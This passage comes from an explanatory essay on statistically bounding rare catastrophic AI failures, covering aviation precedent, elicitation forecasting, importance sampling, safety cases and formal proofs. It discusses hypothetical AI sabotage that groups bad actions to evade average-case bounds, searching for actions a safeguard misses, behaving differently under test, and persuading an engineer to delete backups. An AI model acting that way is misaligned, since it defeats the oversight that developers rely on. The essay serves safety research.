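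For the same expected total, failures that come in bursts are less likely to happen at all but do more damage when they do. An expected total of 1,000 failures could mean about 1,000 separate ones, or a one-in-a-thousand chance that a faulty update makes a million uses fail together.

### The precedent of aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Aviation authorities require any failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The figure came from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth caused by faults in aircraft systems. The authorities wanted new designs to do no worse, so they divided that rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour among an assumed 100 kinds of catastrophic failure.

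By the rule of three, it would take three billion failure-free hours to show that a flight control program meets this target. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 340 years for 1,000 computers running side by side.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could not establish such rates for software, and that redundancy did not avoid the problem. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft is in danger only if all three fail together. If the failures are independent, this happens once in a billion hours, and a few thousand hours of testing per version would be enough. But experiments had found that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If all three versions fail together once in a million hours, the true rate is 1,000 times the target. Checking for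 these joint failures takes about as much testing as checking the whole system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They asked how much a long run without failure should raise our confidence in the future. Their answer for continuous operation has a simple counterpart for separate uses. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, then after n uses without a failure, the chance that the next m uses also go well is

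(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After a million uses without a failure, a system has about an even chance of getting through a million more without one, but only a 0.1% chance of getting through a billion. Someone with strong prior reasons to think the system safe would calculate better odds, but mostly because of those reasons rather than the tests. Gradual release has the same limitation. If each stage has ten times as many uses as all the earlier stages together, a system that has never failed has only a 9% chance of completing the next stage without a failure.

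Aviation authorities therefore set requirements for how engineers design, review and test software, rather than asking for a measured failure rate. AI developers can test more easily, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and can afford three million short prompts. However, nobody can review a neural network line by line as engineers review flight software. Developers also have to restart the count for each new version of a model, because the earlier tests were of a different system.

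### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Several newer methods estimate rare failure rates from far fewer tests. Each adds an assumption, and for trained models the estimates currently come without guarantees.

Jones and colleagues note that a pass-or-fail result discards information, since a model that refuses a request in one test might comply once in 10,000 attempts. Developers can measure this probability by sampling many responses. For one specific response, they can also calculate it by multiplying the probabilities the model gives each token. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and forecast the highest p among many more queries than the developer has tested.

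1. Convert each test query's p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative.
4. Among n queries, the highest score should be roughly where S = 1/n. Solving for it gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert back to a probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

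The straight line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities above 1 in 57,000, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above 1 in 1,000. Going from 1 in 100 queries to 1 in 1,000 then multiplies −ln p by 0.63, from about 10.9 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 2.75, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 6% of the time.

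Most of the experiments used requests for dangerous information about ten chemicals and nine biological topics. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each, then measured how likely four Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

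The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But many of the true probabilities were tiny, so even a large ratio could be a small absolute difference.

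A smaller experiment sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. In some cases, no test query drew out the information more than half the time, but a later query did. The method predicted 75% of these cases, so a developer relying on it would have had no warning of the rest. Jones and colleagues also tested how often different system prompts led a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no tested prompt had made the model favour the misaligned answer.

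The method also combines the measured and forecast probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one harmful response among all the queries. With 100,000 queries, this chance can exceed 99% even if each query has only a one-in-20,000 chance of producing a harmful response.

The added assumption is that the straight line continues. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, offers some support. Its central theorem is that if the distribution of a sample's maximum, after rescaling, settles into a stable shape as the sample grows, that shape must be one of three. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight. The theorem doesn't give the number of queries needed to get close to that shape. The ten highest scores among 1,000 queries contain no information about a trigger that appears once in ten million queries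 and works by a different mechanism.

Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking this would require millions or billions of queries. Their forecasts have no error bars and don't cover attackers who adapt. A high forecast is still a good reason to delay a release, but a low one is much weaker evidence of safety because about a third of the forecasts were too low.

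### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling makes a rare failure common and then corrects for the change. In Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the researchers alter a model so that it gives harmful responses more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful response by its likelihood ratio. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of response x under the original and altered models, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, then

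P(harm) = the average of h(x) · p(x)/q(x) over responses drawn from the altered model.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model does so half the time. 500 samples from the original have about a 5% chance of including even one harmful response, while 500 from the altered model include about 250. If each of those 250 is 1/5,000 as likely under the original model as under the altered one, weighting them by that ratio gives an estimated rate for the original of 250 × (1/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000.

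Angell and colleagues build the altered model by comparing the original's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the average difference to its internal state while it writes. This pushes it towards harmful responses. To keep the likelihood ratios from varying too much, they blend the altered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

The researchers tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Each model first gave one response per request, always choosing the most likely next token, and then gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response.

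| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures depend on the classifier that judged the responses. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to draw a harmful response even from a perfectly safe model. The low figure for Olmo implies that the classifier wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's responses, though the rate may differ for other models.

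Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, which made it practical to measure how much wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to elicit harm. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful response from 0.02% to 45%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from other wordings of the same request.

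They also used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could end up in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would probably be harder.

The extra assumption is that the altered model fails in the same ways as the original, only more often. If the altered model can produce every response that the original can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many runs, but the estimate from a single run can still be far too low. Suppose half of the original model's probability of a harmful response comes from a kind of response that the altered model gives once in a million attempts. A run of 1,000 samples would almost always miss it, and the estimate would be about half the true risk.

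Importance sampling also doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee, which has to cover failures nobody has anticipated. Suppose no response is more than M times as likely under the original model as under the altered one. A failure with probability r under the original then has probability at least r/M under the altered model. If n samples from the altered model contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on r is about 3M/n. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so M can't be less than 1, and the limit can't be lower than the 3/n of ordinary sampling. M may be enormous for long responses because the ratios multiply from token to token. Importance sampling can still give much better estimates of failures that someone has anticipated.

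The evidence for accuracy also covers only probabilities of about one in 10,000 or higher, because the comparison left out requests that drew no harmful response in 10,000 ordinary samples. Some of the reported estimates are far smaller. One for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², and confirming it by ordinary sampling would take hundreds of billions of responses. The experiments covered single-turn requests to models that don't reason before answering, although the formula extends to longer conversations and to reasoning models.

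### Estimating from a network's internals

Importance sampling works only if someone can produce examples of the failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) describes a case where this is infeasible. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string of, say, 256 bits. No practical search can find an input that produces one chosen string, but we can easily estimate the string's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wanted to estimate the probabilities of rare model outputs in a similar way, without finding examples.

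The experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random text. For each combination, the researchers ran the model about 4.3 billion times and chose 256 tokens that it predicted on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities from 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

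The better of their two methods that use the model's internals records the final internal representation from each run and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic runs that produce the token.

This method beat ordinary sampling, but two forms of importance sampling did better. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before comparing the methods, using a curve fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer studying a real rare failure would not have those probabilities. The task was also much simpler than predicting harmful behaviour, because each output was a single token and the input tokens were independent.

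Understanding a network's structure could, in principle, save much more testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by ordinary sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the conditions separately takes only about three million.

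Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant software applies here too. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC hopes to use the structure of the network and its inputs to show that the conditions are independent, instead of assuming it. The proposal therefore depends on how well its method can find that structure.

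ARC's most recent results are for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. In these simple networks, each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to the results. The researchers choose the weights at random, then estimate the network's average output over random inputs without running it.

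They summarise the values in each layer by their means, covariances and some higher-order cumulants, which measure how a distribution departs from a bell curve. Starting from the known statistics of the inputs, they approximate each layer's statistics from those of the layer before. Tracking more statistics gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

For networks of width w, Wu and colleagues prove that the method can reach a typical error of ε in time proportional to w/ε². Ordinary sampling takes time proportional to w²/ε², which is w times as long. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions between them, and an error target no larger than about 1/w. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

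The method's advantage over sampling was even greater for rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as N ordinary samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. Sampling is almost useless for events that rare because N samples would usually contain no examples.

The theorem's guarantee is an average over networks with random weights, much as conformal coverage is an average over calibration sets. Training selects weights for the behavior they produce, so a trained network is not a typical draw from that collection. Training can also create higher-order patterns of the kind the method leaves out. ARC acknowledges that the method must change before it can handle trained networks, and proposes recording the important patterns as training creates them. It has also announced a public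 contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

### Whether the general problem is tractable

Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that any method can quickly and accurately estimate rare failures in every network. A network can compute any logical formula with k true-or-false variables. A random input satisfies the formula with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ if the formula has a solution, and zero otherwise. A precise enough estimator could therefore decide whether a solution exists. That problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves it in polynomial time for every formula.

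The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts this and argues for a weaker goal, which is to learn enough about how training shaped a network to detect deliberate catastrophic behaviour, even if exact probabilities remain out of reach. As an analogy, suppose someone picks a formula at random, and each of its C clauses involves three different variables. A random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, and multiplying these gives an estimate of (7/8)ᶜ for the probability that it satisfies them all. This is the correct average over random formulas, but it could be badly wrong for a formula that someone selected because it had many solutions. Knowing how they selected it would allow a better estimate, and ARC hopes to use knowledge of training in the same way.

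The layer-by-layer approach can fail even on simple networks. The centre describes one whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and whose second layer computes the same function again and checks that the answers match, which they always do. An estimator that keeps no record of how the first layer got its answer treats the two answers as independent coin flips and predicts that they match half the time.

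Hidden structure could cause worse errors. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. In a 2026 overview of the agenda, an ARC researcher concludes that ordinary analysis of a finished network would be hopeless if its weights were scrambled this way. This is another reason ARC wants to observe training as it happens.

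A former ARC researcher is more pessimistic, calling the problem "extremely hard, potentially impossible" in the post *Low Probability Estimation*. The post's example is estimating the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that the researcher does not see how to add up their probabilities.

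The same post argues that a perfect understanding of the network would not be enough. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about eight times in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones, and the network's weights may not contain that correlation. ARC replies that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. The author calls this reasonable but expects it to help little in predicting accidental failures, because a model usually doesn't know how often they will happen. A model planning a deliberate failure may have some estimate of when its opportunity will come, but the author doesn't see how ARC's method would help extract that estimate, which lies in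 the model's reasoning about its plan and not in the distribution of inputs.

The post predates the results on random networks, but those results don't answer its main objection, because they don't cover trained language models. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the project only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI becomes broadly superhuman. The director thinks every network's behaviour very likely has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one is about as easy as training the network. If the approach is going to fail, the director sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

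## Whether an average-case bound counts against a single catastrophe

Suppose a developer manages to show that a system fails catastrophically at most once in a million uses. Sceptics argue that even this gives no assurance:

1. A single catastrophic failure is unacceptable.
2. An average-case bound allows failures at some positive rate.
3. People will use the system a very large number of times.
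4. Nobody can correct a catastrophe after it happens.
5. So the bound gives no assurance against catastrophe.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) comes closest to making the whole argument. Yao writes that when one failure could be existential, "average-case analysis becomes a dangerous comfort", and that society has "no ability to learn from existential failure". In Yao's example, an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days, or 31 times a year.

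Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a similar case under the heading "Tail Risks Dominate at Scale". Even a tiny failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses, a system that copies itself can spread one failure to many others, and competition may favour systems that drift away from safe behaviour. But Großmann draws a weaker conclusion, that making failures rare does not "practically" solve the alignment problem, and accepts that many applications don't need perfect behaviour.

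### What "unacceptable" can mean

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we would not let it happen even once. The paper nevertheless measures a learning algorithm partly by its probability of catastrophic failure. On that measure, an algorithm with a lower probability is better, even if the probability isn't zero.

Calling a catastrophe "unacceptable" can mean that no benefit would make up for it if it happened. That is plausible, but the sceptical argument depends on the stronger claim that no positive probability of catastrophe is tolerable. Every available option, including not building the system, may carry some chance of catastrophe. If so, a rule against any positive probability would exclude every option and give no basis for choosing among them. Treating the harm as infinite causes the same problem, because a one-in-ten chance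 and a one-in-ten-million chance of infinite harm have the same expected harm.

When the harm is finite, any real reduction in its probability lowers the expected harm. If a disaster would kill a million people, cutting its probability from 1% to 0.01% reduces expected deaths from 10,000 to 100.

Yao's own account of risk tolerance also allows positive probabilities. It uses the F–N curve, a standard tool in risk analysis that sets the highest tolerable frequency F for an accident that kills D people:

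F · Dᵃ ≤ k,

where k and a are constants and a is at least 1. If a = 1 and society tolerates an accident that kills 100 people once in 1,000 years, it tolerates one that kills 10,000 once in 100,000 years. The tolerable frequency approaches zero as the potential harm grows without limit, but it is positive for any particular harm. The curve therefore supports demanding a very strict bound, but not dismissing all bounds.

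Yao also argues that checking a system's safety is computationally intractable even when some error is tolerable. But the theorem covers only tolerances smaller than the smallest nonzero error rate the system could have, which amounts to allowing no errors.

A bound improves safety only by changing what someone decides to do. Suppose a deployment would bring $10 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. On expected value alone, the deployment is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe over its whole life is below 1%. A valid bound of 0.1% would show that it is, but a bound of 5% would not, because the true probability could be on either side of 1%.

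Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, explains why such calculations are difficult for catastrophes. Cost-benefit analysis works when people can estimate probabilities with reasonable confidence, but catastrophes are often unprecedented or extremely rare. A valid bound would supply the missing number, but if its conditions are in doubt, the calculation should include that doubt too. In the example, a 2% chance that real cases differ dangerously from test cases would matter far more than the 0.1%.

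### How many uses a bound can cover

If each use causes a catastrophe with probability at most α, the probability of at least one catastrophe in N uses is at most N × α. This holds even if the failures depend on one another.

With α at one in a million, the limit is 0.1% for 1,000 uses and 10% for 100,000 uses. At a million uses it reaches 100% and is uninformative. The sceptical argument therefore holds for a popular chatbot, but not for a system that operators consult 50 times a year when restarting nuclear reactors, since that amounts to only 1,000 uses over 20 years.

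Yao gets 31 catastrophes a year by counting every wrong decision as catastrophic. If only one wrong decision in 1,000 were catastrophic, the same system would cause a catastrophe about once in 32 years, which is still far too often for an existential catastrophe. Because the rate depends so heavily on this fraction, a developer should bound catastrophic failures separately from ordinary errors, even though rarer failures need far more testing.

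### When errors can be corrected

Average performance is enough in low-stakes situations, according to *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021). A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so developers can notice bad behaviour and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens.

The formal definition uses three quantities. The system makes T decisions in total. No single decision can change the total value achieved by more than ρ, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. The developer needs k decisions' worth of time to retrain the system on what it has done. The goal is for the system's total value to fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times

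ρ · k · √T.

Suppose the constant is 1, one decision can lose at most $1, and retraining takes 1,000 decisions. Over a billion decisions, the shortfall is at most about $32 million, or 3 cents per decision. Over 100 billion decisions, the limit per decision falls to about 0.3 cents. Early mistakes matter less and less because the developer keeps correcting them. If one decision could lose $1 trillion, the same formula would allow losses larger than the world economy.

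Low stakes also make changes in the inputs less dangerous. The system may perform badly after a change, but it does little harm in total before retraining adapts it to the new inputs. The online method of Gibbs and Candès also relies on correction. Christiano's argument still depends on a training objective that identifies bad decisions. The mathematical guarantee covers only convex losses, which have no false low points where training can get stuck. The losses used to train neural networks aren't convex, though Christiano expects similar behaviour in practice.

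A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, things can deteriorate gradually without any single decision looking bad. An average-case bound wouldn't reveal this, because reviewers would have labelled each step as acceptable.

When mistakes are irreparable, an algorithm can perform well on average and still be certain to cause a disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees rely on every mistake being recoverable. The paper's objective is instead to maximise the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, which is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each round.

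Suppose one system has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is about 37%. A second system is perfectly safe in 999 rounds and certain to cause a catastrophe in the remaining one. Its average is also 99.9%, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is zero. Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor for help a limited number of times. The second system could become perfectly safe by asking once, if it could recognise the fatal round, but the first would have to keep asking.

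### Catastrophes that take many failures

Some catastrophes require many separate bad actions, and a bound on the average can limit how likely those are to accumulate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking data.

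Buhl and colleagues propose training the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge rewards the winner. They hope to show that this keeps the share of bad actions below some ε, and that continued training holds it there. Finally, they would argue that effective sabotage needs at least Z bad actions in one run, because the paper must pass repeated checks.

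If the agent takes n actions in a run and each is bad with probability at most ε, the expected number of bad actions is at most nε. Markov's inequality then gives

P(at least Z bad actions) ≤ nε/Z.

With 1,000 actions, an error rate of one in 1,000 and sabotage that requires Z = 10 bad actions, the probability of sabotage is at most 10%. If bad actions were independent, it would be only about one in ten million. But an agent trying to sabotage the research would group its bad actions together, for example by taking ten in every tenth run and none in the others, which would keep its average at one in 1,000. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system uses its errors as harmfully as it can, so the 10% bound is the appropriate one. To lower it, the developer must reduce the error rate or make sabotage require more bad actions.

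The argument weakens if the agent becomes capable enough to do the same damage with fewer actions, or if separate runs can coordinate so that their bad actions add up. Großmann's example of a system that copies itself is an extreme case, since one successful escape could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a few actions can cause a catastrophe and retraining comes too late. For these settings, they suggest evaluating candidate actions before the system carries any out. They also suggest that people may judge the most severe errors most accurately, so that the remaining errors do little harm. They regard both ideas as uncertain, and say that current techniques don't support a strong argument even in low-stakes settings.

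### Bounding a safeguard's miss rate

A developer can also bound how often a safeguard misses a dangerous action, instead of how often the whole system fails. If a catastrophe requires the system to attempt a dangerous action and the safeguard to miss it, then

P(catastrophe) = P(attempt) × P(miss, given an attempt).

If each probability on the right is at most one in 1,000, a catastrophe happens on average at most once in a million uses. This doesn't assume that the system and the safeguard fail independently, because the miss rate covers only the cases in which the system makes an attempt.

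Dividing the problem this way saves much testing. For 95% confidence in each figure, the developer needs about 3,000 ordinary tests in which the system attempts nothing dangerous and 3,000 dangerous attempts that are all caught by the safeguard. Testing the whole system to the same standard would take about three million runs. However, the developer usually has to stage the dangerous attempts, and the measured miss rate applies to the system's real attempts only if they resemble the staged ones. They won't if the system searches for actions the safeguard will miss.

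Adding a second safeguard may not reduce the rate of missed dangerous actions. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proves that, without any assumption about how two safeguards' misses are related, the rate at which both miss can be as high as the lower of their individual rates. If each safeguard misses one dangerous action in 1,000, the joint miss rate can therefore also be one in 1,000. It would be one in a million if the misses were independent.

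A middle case allows for a shared cause that can disable every safeguard at once, such as a software fault or a type of request that all of them misread. Suppose this cause is present with probability at most γ. Suppose also that when it is absent, the safeguards miss independently, with probabilities of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Then

P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) · ε₁ · ε₂ · …

If two safeguards each miss one in 1,000, and a shared cause with probability one in 10,000 makes both miss, the limit on the chance that both miss is about one in 9,900. That is roughly 100 times the one in a million expected if the safeguards were independent. A third safeguard affected by the same cause lowers the limit only to about one in 10,000, and adding more cannot lower it below that.

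A much weaker safeguard could help more if the shared cause didn't affect it. If it missed one dangerous action in ten, independently of everything else, it would lower the limit from one in 9,900 to about one in 99,000. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) similarly argues that researchers should often choose a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others over a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances.

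Even a modest correlation matters when misses are rare. Eslamimehr also gives the exact joint miss rate for two safeguards whose misses have correlation r:

ε₁ε₂ + r · √(ε₁(1 − ε₁) · ε₂(1 − ε₂)).

If two safeguards each miss one in 1,000 cases, a correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises the rate at which both miss from one in a million to about one in 9,900. The developer therefore has to test the safeguards together, as with redundant flight software. If an attacker can trigger the shared cause of these misses at will, its past frequency doesn't predict how often it will occur.

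### How often AI safeguards fail together

Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated when models share a developer or architecture, and when both models are accurate. Developers who build each safeguard from the best available model may therefore end up with safeguards that are less independent than they expect.

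In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Layered safeguards don't have to use a majority vote, since a system can block an action if any one of them objects. The relevant figure is then the share of questions that all 15 models got wrong, which was 1.6%. If their errors had been independent, this would have required the models to be wrong at least 76% of the time on average. Models that poor could hardly have achieved the majority vote's accuracy, so the errors must have been strongly correlated. The test used legal questions rather than dangerous actions, and some questions may have been unusually hard or badly worded. But dangerous actions can also vary in how hard they are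 to detect, and a disguise that fools one monitor may fool the rest.

Dung and Mai examined whether seven methods for making AI systems safe in the first place share weaknesses. They compared the methods against seven general conditions that might make one fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a system that pretends to be aligned. Three methods that are easy to add to current training had almost all the same weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Six of the seven could fail if the AI generalised from its safety training in a dangerous way. The analysis rests on argument rather than measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It still gives a good reason not to multiply these methods' failure rates together.

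### Proofs that cover every input

A worst-case proof may be an alternative when an average-case bound is too weak. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks guarantees by the situations they cover. An empirical guarantee covers tested inputs, a distributional guarantee covers inputs from a stated distribution, and a universal guarantee covers every action the AI could output.

One way to get a universal guarantee is to analyse the ordinary software that carries out an agent's actions instead of the AI itself. The software accepts a fixed list of action types, such as writing a file, and a policy states which effects on the outside world are permitted. The proof assumes nothing about which actions the AI will request. It shows that each request produces either a permitted effect or no effect, and leaves the software in a state where the same is true of the next request. By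 induction, the policy holds for any sequence of requests. Moon and Varshney used the program Dafny to check such a proof for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents.

This kind of guarantee avoids many of the problems that undermine average-case bounds. It still holds if an attacker controls the AI, or if the AI searches for loopholes or behaves differently when tested, because the proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its actions.

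The proof assumes that every external effect passes through the verified software. Moon and Varshney exclude faults in the operating system and hardware, and mention a serious flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. Their method also can't establish that what the AI writes is true. If the policy allows an agent to send email, the agent could comply with the policy while persuading an engineer to delete the backups.

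Ranking a universal proof above a distributional bound is fair only when both concern the same kind of failure. A universal proof about file deletion is stronger than a distributional bound on file deletion, but it doesn't cover wrong medical answers, which a distributional bound can.

A more ambitious proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, would extend proofs to the consequences of an AI's actions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the model, and that having an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a strong assumption. Dung and Mai add that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow to rule out some catastrophes.

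*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, similarly describes worst-case proofs as difficult for large systems and dependent on assumptions about the environment, and probabilistic guarantees as more practical but weaker. Some participants also worried that designing for exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it became less safe. A car that brakes hard for every shadow would be one example.

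The two kinds of guarantee can be put on the same scale. If a proof's assumptions include a specification that rules out the catastrophe in question, then

with a proof: P(catastrophe) ≤ P(the assumptions are false);

with an average-case bound: P(catastrophe) ≤ N · α + P(the assumptions are false).

The proof and the coverage guarantee rest on different assumptions. The proof has the advantage that its limit doesn't grow with the number of uses. For a billion uses, N · α is too large to be informative unless α is far below one in a billion, so a proof may be the only practical option. For 1,000 uses with α at one in a million, N · α is only 0.1%, and the better guarantee is the one with the more believable assumptions. That is often the proof, because it is easier to believe that all of an agent's payments pass through one program than that next year's attackers will resemble last year's.

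A developer can also use a proof and an average-case bound together. In the earlier example of an assistant that makes payments, a limit of $1,000 per payment made it practical to bound the average loss. A proof that the software enforces this limit would cover every payment the assistant could request. The average-case bound would then cover smaller mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier, which are hard to rule out in a formal policy. In Christiano's terms, the proof lowers ρ, which brings a high-stakes setting closer to a low-stakes one.

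### A billion answers and one decision

A chatbot might give a billion answers, each of which a user can check and correct. If at most one answer in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong answer costs someone $2 of time, the expected cost is at most $2 million, or a fifth of a cent per answer. At least one wrong answer is practically certain at that error rate, but that hardly matters, and the operator needs to know little beyond the average.

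An AI might have to decide, once, whether to release a self-spreading genetic change into a wild mosquito population, and nobody could reverse the release. Deciding only once is not a problem for a coverage guarantee, which applies to one new case. A valid bound of one in 1,000 would mean at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong decision, which could be very reassuring.

To get a valid bound, the developer would need about 1,000 comparable decisions whose correct answers are known, and no such collection exists. Simulated releases could supply the cases, but the guarantee would then depend on the assumption that the real release is exchangeable with the simulated ones, which the developer can't test with a single decision.

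Irreversibility alone doesn't cause this problem. Removing a patient's kidney is irreversible too, but a hospital may have thousands of earlier cases with known outcomes. If new patients resemble the earlier ones, an average-case bound on wrong recommendations is valid and useful. The mosquito decision is different because it has no precedents.

The sceptical argument is strongest for an agent that makes a billion decisions, any of which could do irreversible harm. Even a failure rate of one in a billion would then give no useful limit on the chance of catastrophe. If the developer restricted the agent's permissions so that only 1,000 of those decisions could do irreversible harm, a bound of one in a million on the failure rate for those decisions would limit the chance of catastrophe to 0.1%. The same bound averaged over all the agent's decisions would not be enough, because it allows 1,000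 failures, and these could all occur in the 1,000 decisions that can do irreversible harm.
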